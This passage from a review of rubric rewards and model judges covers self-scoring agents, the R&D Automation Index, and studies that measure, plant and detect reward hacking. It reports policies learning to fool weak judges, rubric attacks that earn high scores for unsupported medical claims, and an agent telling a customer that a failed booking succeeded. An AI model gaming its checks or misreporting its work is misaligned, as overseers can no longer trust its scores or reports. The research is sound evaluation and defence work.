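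The self-reviews found many of the same faults as the experts, including hand-picked data and conclusions that went too far, but they listed serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which can make a paper more honest without making it more interesting. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction later. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

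The stopping rules didn't work well either. The researchers wanted the agents to explore ideas for 48 hours before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agent studying personas settled on a method after five hours. Both agents received an extra 24 hours after first reporting that they were done. They still finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their papers hadn't met their own standard.

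Lack of technical skill wasn't the main reason the agents failed. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every software problem themselves, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. A second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but the scores were low enough that a modest bias wouldn't change the verdict.

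These errors were caught because experts had spent months on the same questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that without that advantage, research on hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A model that gave its own flawed work a high score would make this worse, because the score would increase confidence in the work without providing new evidence that it was correct.

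### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also used model judgements in an official statistic. In September 2026, it introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

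Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude helped rate its own contribution.

AL3 and AL4 are close enough for small rating errors to matter. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is rated AL4, about 64% is rated AL3. Suppose the raters wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4. Then about 71% of the work would actually be at AL3, and Claude would lead only 19%. Errors in the other direction could make the reported 26% too low. Work records may also leave out decisions that people made in conversation, or describe a person's close direction as light supervision.

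The rise since February is harder to explain by leniency alone. If the same raters had always wrongly promoted a tenth of AL3 work, and such work was already common in February, that month's figure would have been well above 1%. But changes in the rating model, the prompts or how staff recorded their work could still account for part of the increase.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. To check the models' ratings, outside researchers could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing how the models rated them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which should make this check possible.

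Asking the staff instead might not give a better answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about model use. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The outside raters would need to see what people and Claude did on each task, not just ask either of them who led.

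## Training a model on a score it helped to write

Rewarding the wrong draft in training makes the model more likely to write similar ones, whereas the harm from only selecting the wrong draft usually ends with that draft. The same judge also scores the later drafts, so over thousands of updates a small flaw in the score can lead the model to repeat the same mistake regularly.

Much of the work on rubric rewards uses a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round goes as follows:

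1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. The system combines the verdicts into one reward per answer, usually with a weighted sum.
4. The system compares the rewards within the group, then updates the weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so.

The comparison in step 4 gives each answer an advantage,

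$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the model learns most from the last one. But if the judge wrongly credits the second answer with an important criterion, its reward might rise to 0.8. Its advantage then becomes 1.34, while that of the best answer falls to 0.45. A single false verdict has changed which answer the model learns to imitate.

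An error that raises all four rewards equally cancels out, but one that raises the reward for only some answers does damage, because training makes those answers more common.

### From self-rewarding models to rubric rewards

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, is an early example of the approach. They had a model judge answers, turned its judgements into preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO.

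In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a model's verdicts directly as the reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown puzzles while an unchanged copy of the model marked each solution right or wrong. With three of the four judge prompts they tried, the model in training found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward diverged from its true success rate. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. But they had refined that prompt to make the judge accept fewer wrong solutions, which requires knowing which solutions are wrong.

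They then had the model write its own practice integrals, solve them and mark the solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, which they report as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the model is better. In another experiment, training with GPT-4o as the judge raised a stronger solver's score from 50% to 67%. A judge can apparently improve a model that is better at the task than it is, at least when checking is easier than solving. Integration meets that condition because differentiating a proposed integral is much easier than finding it.

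Rubrics extended this kind of training to questions with no single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer. The table shows scores out of 100 on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Methods that needed a rubric for each prompt used rubrics written by GPT-4o.

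| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training (the standard instruction-tuned model) | 23.6 |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 24.9 |
| The same general rubric for every prompt | 24.7 |
| A mark for similarity to the reference answer | 31.6 |
| A rubric for each prompt, with a weighted sum | 29.8 |
| A rubric for each prompt, with one overall mark | 31.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase from 24.9 to 31.9. The gain over the reward that used the reference answer directly was only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from information in the reference answer, which the rubric passes on in a different form. The general rubric, which lacked this information, did no better than no rubric. On multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method scored 38.6% and the reference-answer method 37.8%, a difference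 well within the variation between repeated evaluations.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. The score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.4, in a set-up with different training prompts. They suggest that such criteria are hard for models to write because the model has to predict how the policy will fail.

Developers of large models also use rubric rewards, but Shan and Shao found that the documentation is often incomplete, so most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller open-weight models.

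### Letting the policy write criteria during training

A model stops learning from a fixed rubric once all its answers meet it. A model that writes new criteria as it trains could avoid this, but it could also raise its reward by writing criteria it already meets. Three methods from 2026 are designed to prevent this.

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) rely on maths problems with known answers in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*. In their method, RLCER, the same model solves each problem and, given a different prompt, writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate model that doesn't change during training applies the criteria.

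A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer, measured across several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets four right. If three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5, so the criterion counts. A criterion that all eight meet doesn't count, because it can't separate right attempts from wrong ones. The model's reward for writing criteria is the share of them that count, so it gains nothing by writing ones that every attempt meets.

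The known answers are the external signal here. In one test, Sheng and colleagues stopped rewarding correct answers and rewarded only the reasoning. The model still improved, whereas random rewards didn't help. But the method, as defined, still uses the known answers to determine which criteria count, so the test doesn't show that the model could have improved without them.

Using both rewards produced small gains over ordinary training on correct answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points and the 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.9. The paper describes the gains as a "free lunch", though it lists longer training time as a limitation.

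*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a rubric and then an answer in the same output. A separately trained judge checks the answer against both this rubric and a "golden" rubric from the OpenRubrics dataset, and the golden rubric is the external signal. A further reward for rubric length is highest at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. This stops the model from writing a single trivial criterion, but nothing directly stops it from writing ten easy ones.

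The table compares training with each rubric alone and with both together. The middle column gives the average score on three tests of instruction-following. The last column shows how accurately another model judged answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, when it used the trained model's rubrics.

| Rubric used for the reward | Instruction-following | Accuracy of a judge using the model's rubrics |
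|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Golden only | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Self-written only | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

Training the model on its own rubrics improved its answers as much as training it on the golden ones, but made the rubrics it wrote less useful to a judge. Yu and colleagues think the self-written rubrics help by making the model's answer more consistent with its own plan. That can't be the full explanation, because training on golden rubrics alone raised this consistency on IFEval from 58.9 to 68.7, almost as high as the 69.0 reached with self-written rubrics alone.

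The result is still encouraging for instruction-following, where the request states many of the requirements. A worse rubric would matter more for a request like the museum curator's. Training was also short, with the best results after about 90 steps, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains on its own rubrics for much longer.

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempt the hardest version of the task, using medical, scientific and creative questions that have no known answers. For each question, the model being trained writes eight answers, then uses them to write four sets of new criteria. An unchanged copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. GPT-OSS-120B, also unchanged, grades the answers on the remaining criteria.

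The policy's reward for a set of criteria depends on how many criteria pass the check, how many distinguish between the eight answers, and how closely the resulting scores agree with those from the other sets. A criterion that every answer meets therefore earns less. The system also stores useful criteria for each question and removes a criterion once every answer meets it.

Very little of this comes from outside the policy. The starting model wrote the fixed rubrics that supplement the new criteria, and it also checks the new criteria. Agreement between sets of criteria resembles a majority vote, since the same model wrote every set and may have misread the question the same way each time. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The main external influence is GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger and comes from another family, but it only applies the criteria.

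Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained models on five benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3 before training, 52.9 after training on fixed rubrics and 56.3 with EvoRubric. When an untrained model of the same size supplied the new criteria, the average was 53.2, so updating the rubric helped very little by itself. On HealthBench, EvoRubric scored 5.6 points higher than the version with the untrained rubric writer. This lead fell to 2.1 points when the policy earned no reward for writing good criteria.

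The check by the starting model was also important. Human annotators found that 5% of the final criteria for 20 medical prompts were invalid. Without the check, 39% were invalid, and the model's score on a Chinese medical benchmark fell to 47.8, below the 49.3 it had before training.

### What a weak judge teaches

In all of these methods, a model judges whether the criteria are met, so a rising reward may mean only that the policy has learned what the judge accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation only. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria,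 while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the whole panel rejects some of them, with a total weight of 26, the rate is 65%.

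| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of what the model had newly "learned" to be wrong. The judge's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate measure, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate.

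These percentages describe only new credits, not the whole score. They could rise somewhat even if the policy weren't exploiting the judge, because random errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the number of wrong credits also grew, and random errors wouldn't explain the fall on HealthBench. The measure is also conservative because it requires all three panel members to reject a criterion.

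Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require a reply about a missed dose to warn against doubling the next one and explain the risk of bleeding, and the judge might pass a reply that gives only the warning. In another 35%, the judge credited the reply with something it didn't say. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but less precise, such as general advice about dosage. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

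### A better rubric score and a worse answer

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model they had trained using the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

Both results can be true because the judges looked for the reply that covered more of the listed points when they had the rubric, and for the better reply overall when they didn't. The trained model covered more points, but its replies were longer, contained more false claims and wandered off topic more. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7 when it judged without the rubric.

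| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This trade raised the total score because the rubrics put about 90.2% of their weight on things that a reply should contain and only 8.6% on being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the share of criteria of the first kind that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share for the second kind from 51.6% to 49.6%. The first change added about 13.4 points to the total score, and the second subtracted about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every criterion of the second kind, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, and its total score would still have risen.

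These rubrics came from RubricHub, which uses language models to generate them from reference answers. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead, and the weak "mistakes to avoid" in *Rubrics as Rewards* point to the same difficulty. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which also have this imbalance, though in a milder form, with 76.1% of their weight on things to include and 22.5% on correctness or things to avoid. The researchers didn't train on human-written rubrics, so it isn't clear whether those would have prevented the decline.

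The panel's judgments without a rubric aren't conclusive either, because no people compared the complete replies and the researchers trained each model only once. However, model judges often favour longer answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias is less likely to explain the result. The same trained model had also improved on HealthBench's rubrics, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

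Using a stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best of the four training runs, science with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model in only 37.6% of comparisons.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

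Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how probable the policy found each answer with and without the rubric in view. They call the average difference the self-internalisation gap:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big]$$

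where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in answer $y$. For example, an answer might have an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.2. As the model learns to write, unprompted, the kind of answer that it would write with the rubric in view, the gap moves towards zero.

The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing or widened again partway through, at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked. This change was not visible in the weak judge's own reward, which was at or near its highest at the end. Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97.

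The signal takes little compute and seems useful, but it is imprecise. Its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, which is a wide margin when the medical model's HealthBench score had peaked by step 200. It also measures only whether the model has absorbed the rubric, not whether the rubric is any good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. The signal could therefore help a developer detect that the policy is fooling the judge, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

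### Changing which criteria count

A policy that writes new criteria during training could, in principle, add the penalties that a fixed rubric lacks. EvoRubric provides slight evidence of this. In blind comparisons on 50 medical prompts, people rated its answers against those from the method with an untrained rubric writer. EvoRubric's largest advantages were in conciseness and relevance, the two qualities that worsened most in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and it did slightly worse on completeness.

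Overall, though, people preferred EvoRubric's answer on 21 prompts and the other model's on 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models had also trained on rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found the problem in their work through a comparison with the original model, which this evaluation did not include.

A simpler remedy is to keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove about 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. Their intuition is that a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways usually still scores higher. They don't claim to have established this mechanism.

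The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model at its best and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best | Medicine: late average | Science: best | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
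| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. With half the criteria dropped, the science model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, so dropout is most useful when it's hard to tell when to stop. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run.

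For the smaller models, the late average improved by 0 to 5.3 points, depending on the subject and the dropout rate. The largest model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because too little of the rubric was left. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Repeated criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward clear language and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping the whole group at once raises this to one time in two. This version gave better scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

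Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers. In medicine, its late average was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. This seems to conflict with EvoRubric, where rewarding criteria for separating answers raised the HealthBench score from 38.9 to 45.1. The difference may be due to the judge. With a weak judge, a criterion may separate answers because some of them fool the judge, and giving that criterion more weight then trains the model to fool the judge more often. EvoRubric used GPT-OSS-120B, which is harder to fool, and screened its criteria first. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the judge.

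Dropout also can't add criteria to a rubric. If 90% of the weight rewards putting more into an answer, a random half of the criteria will usually reward that too.

### Finding where the hacking began

If training has gone wrong, a developer needs to know which earlier version of the model to go back to. Methods for finding that version are hard to test, because in ordinary training nobody knows exactly when the reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives a bonus whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. The researchers can then see when the model starts to exploit the bonus.

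They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such set-ups, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. On medical prompts, it started using blessings at about step 68, the chosen words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, so ordinary training did little to discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the model took longer to learn that it earned the bonus. The same order held in the three cases from the other dataset, though six cases are too few to establish a rule.

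A planted bonus could do a lot of damage. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without one, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find the starting point from the training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Over the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 for the best of four general-purpose coding agents. Monitors that looked at each training step separately missed three of the six cases.

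Comparing early and late answers works because a single answer with a blessing in it looks harmless, and the problem shows only in the trend. The agent therefore needs to see some of the damage before it can say when the damage started. Each of the six runs contained one planted habit, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how it would handle several habits at once. The agent can also place the start too late. In the run with the format bonus, it put the start at step 383, while the researchers' main estimate was 301, so a developer who went back to step 383 might keep 82 steps of the training that caused the problem.

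## Testing the objective before and during use

Going back to an earlier version of the model limits the damage, but the developer has still wasted a training run. Testing the rubric and the judge beforehand can expose many of the same faults at much lower cost. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Check that known good answers score higher than known bad ones.
2. Search for bad answers that score well.
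3. Include requests where the right response is to refuse, ask a question or say that the answer is unknown.
4. Have people label a sample of outputs, and measure how often the judge passes the good ones and the bad ones.
5. Repeat the tests on new outputs after optimisation.

The model that wrote the objective can help search for bad answers, but at least some of the evidence about which answers are good has to come from outside the model.

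### Known good and bad answers

The missed-dose rubric fails the first step because it gives the polished reply and the safer blunt one the same score. The curator's rubric also fails, because it doesn't distinguish famous artefacts from obscure ones. Finding either fault takes minutes once someone thinks of the right pair. The most useful pairs, like many of those in RubricBench, include a bad answer that looks good.

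A perfect result on a few pairs is weak evidence. If a rubric misranks a share $e$ of such pairs, it gets $n$ of them all right with probability $(1-e)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when

$$e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 20 pairs with no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. After 100 pairs with no mistakes, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to pairs like the ones tested.

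### Searching for bad answers that score well

Ready-made bad answers contain only the mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a model look for new ones before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the failure.
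2. A verifier grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the failure is real and serious.
4. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the failure.
5. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the new rubric.

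The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs where the better answer was known. Rubrics written directly from the request picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, so extra criteria don't explain the gain.

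Asking the model to criticise its own rubric helped much less. When the attacker described possible failures without writing an answer, accuracy reached only 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because the repairs guarded against unconfirmed failures and so penalised good answers. When the attacker wrote ordinary answers with no deliberate flaw, accuracy was 72.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on having a specific bad answer that the current rubric accepts.

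When used for training, the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small Qwen models and five measures, though often by a small margin. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the next-best method. GPT-4.1-mini gave the training rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the final models, so a judge from another family would have been a better check.

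The main weakness is that the same model acts as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer. If it treats the savings request as an arithmetic problem, it won't flag an answer that assumes an interest rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

### Requests with no honest answer

The savings request is an example of a wider problem, which *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested in September 2026. The benchmark has 169 tasks that nobody can honestly answer as asked. Each comes with a fixed set of documents and a certificate listing what an honest answer must include and must not claim.

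One model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then attacks the rubric by writing an answer designed to score well, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer, $a^*$, and an honest reference answer, $a_0$, using the rubric. Finally, Claude Opus 5 acts as an "oracle" and checks the attack against the certificate. The attack succeeds if

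$$J(a^*)\ge J(a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad a^*\text{ violates the certificate}$$

where $J$ is the rubric score.

One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The answer must be a single percentage to one decimal place, with no hedging, and must be completely faithful to the documents. The documents come from a 2022 review that found no trials of ivermectin for preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so they give no basis for calculating a probability.

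Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric that gives 20 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, on the grounds that no trials exist. It gives another 30 for stating a number and not hedging, and a refusal loses all 30. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents don't support any estimate, scored 36. A lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no chance of working, so the rubric rewarded an unsupported medical claim.

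Qin and colleagues compared eleven rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of those tasks, depending on the model. The table shows six of the models and two fixed rubrics for comparison. The researchers chose the 45 hard tasks because attacks had succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so the rates in that column are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

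| Source of the rubric | Successful attacks, 150 tasks | Successful attacks, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| The certificate, rewritten as a rubric | not tested | 0% |
| A generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |

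The certificate's result of zero shows that a rubric can resist these attacks, though the oracle used the same certificate to check for violations. Seven of the eleven models did at least as badly as the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker, because a criterion such as "state the threshold" specifies exactly what to make up.

Attack success rates also differ widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. For three Claude models, attacks succeeded on 52% to 60% of tasks with too little evidence, but on none where the question had a false premise. A developer who tested only questions with false premises would miss the attacks that succeed on other tasks.

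Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a correction for three comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether the new rubrics rewarded refusing too often.

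That second risk needs a separate test because a rubric that rewards every refusal would resist all these attacks. Qin and colleagues included 48 similar-looking questions that can be answered from the documents. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer first every time. But the generic rubric also did not rank a refusal or a confidently wrong answer above the correct one, so this control catches only very bad rubrics.

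Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacks succeeded against some rubrics but not others. Developers should therefore test the exact rubric they plan to use, since another from the same model may be more or less vulnerable to the attacks.

The attacks are also harsher than ordinary selection. Qin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, then picked the highest-scoring one. An honest answer scored highest on all 13 tasks that had at least one. The other five tasks had no honest answers. With only 13 successes, the true failure rate could still be about 20%, and the researchers didn't test actual training or selection from more than five answers.

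### Changing the final checker

The success rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model used to judge whether an attack violates the certificate. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics by Opus 5, attacks by GPT-5.5 and scores by Haiku, and changed only the oracle. The attacks succeeded on 33.3% of tasks with Opus 5 as the oracle, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing Opus's verdicts and agreed with it on 38, but those were different answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the reference answers that were meant to be honest, and a later check confirmed that they omitted requirements or misattributed a figure. If Opus is too lenient, the headline range of 8% to 26% is too low. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the ranking of the eleven models would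 stay the same with a different oracle.

A success rate from a test like this depends on both the rubric and the checker. Comparing two versions of a rubric with the same checker is reasonable, though the checker may still favour one of them. For an absolute claim, such as "this rubric is safe to train on", people need to judge some of the cases themselves. All three oracles flagged the same 15 attacks and none flagged another nine, which leaves 21 disputed attacks to read. People should also read a sample of the rest, because the oracles all used the same certificates and could share a mistake that a vote among them wouldn't correct.

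### Using outcomes that a program can check

Some tasks have a better final check during development than in use. A program can inspect a simulated shop's database to see whether an agent actually issued a refund, but a company can't issue real refunds just to test its judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated outcomes to improve a rubric that can then work without them.

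The RubricForge method starts with a general rubric, which a judge uses to grade records of an agent's work. RubricForge then shows a model the cases the judge got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and asks for a better rubric. The final rubric is the one whose grades best match the outcomes on a separate set of records. Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge.

In a test on 62 customer-service records, the agent had failed in 52. The judge passed nine of these failures with the general rubric and six with the new one. In one of the three cases that changed, the booking system reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. With the general rubric, the judge gave credit for the confident message, but the new rubric required evidence that the agent had completed the request.

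The number of over-credited failures fell from nine to six, which is a drop of a third, rather than about half as Quinn and colleagues describe it. The difference is only three cases, and the improvement in overall agreement wasn't statistically significant. On a second benchmark, WebShop, the number of failures graded as passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The judge also passed only two of the ten successful records, with either rubric. Quinn and colleagues argue that rejecting a success only leads to a retry, which may be true for a single booking. But in training, a judge that rejects 80% of successes would give the model very little to learn from. A judge that failed every record would have passed no failures and been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for RubricForge. A useful test therefore has to report how the judge treats good outputs as well as bad ones.

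### Correcting for the judge's errors

These two rates also make it possible to estimate how many outputs are really good. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's outputs. People label 100 good and 100 bad ones, and the judge passes 95 of the good and 30 of the bad. If $g$ is the share of good outputs it passes, $b$ the share of bad ones and $\theta$ the true share of good outputs, the overall pass rate is

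$$p=g\theta+b(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-b}{g-b}=\frac{0.80-0.30}{0.95-0.30}\approx0.77$$

So about 77% of the outputs are good. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

The estimate is uncertain because $g$ and $b$ come from only 200 labels. If the judge has graded so many outputs that the error in $p$ is negligible, the variance is approximately

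$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_b}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{g(1-g)}{m_g}}{(g-b)^2}$$

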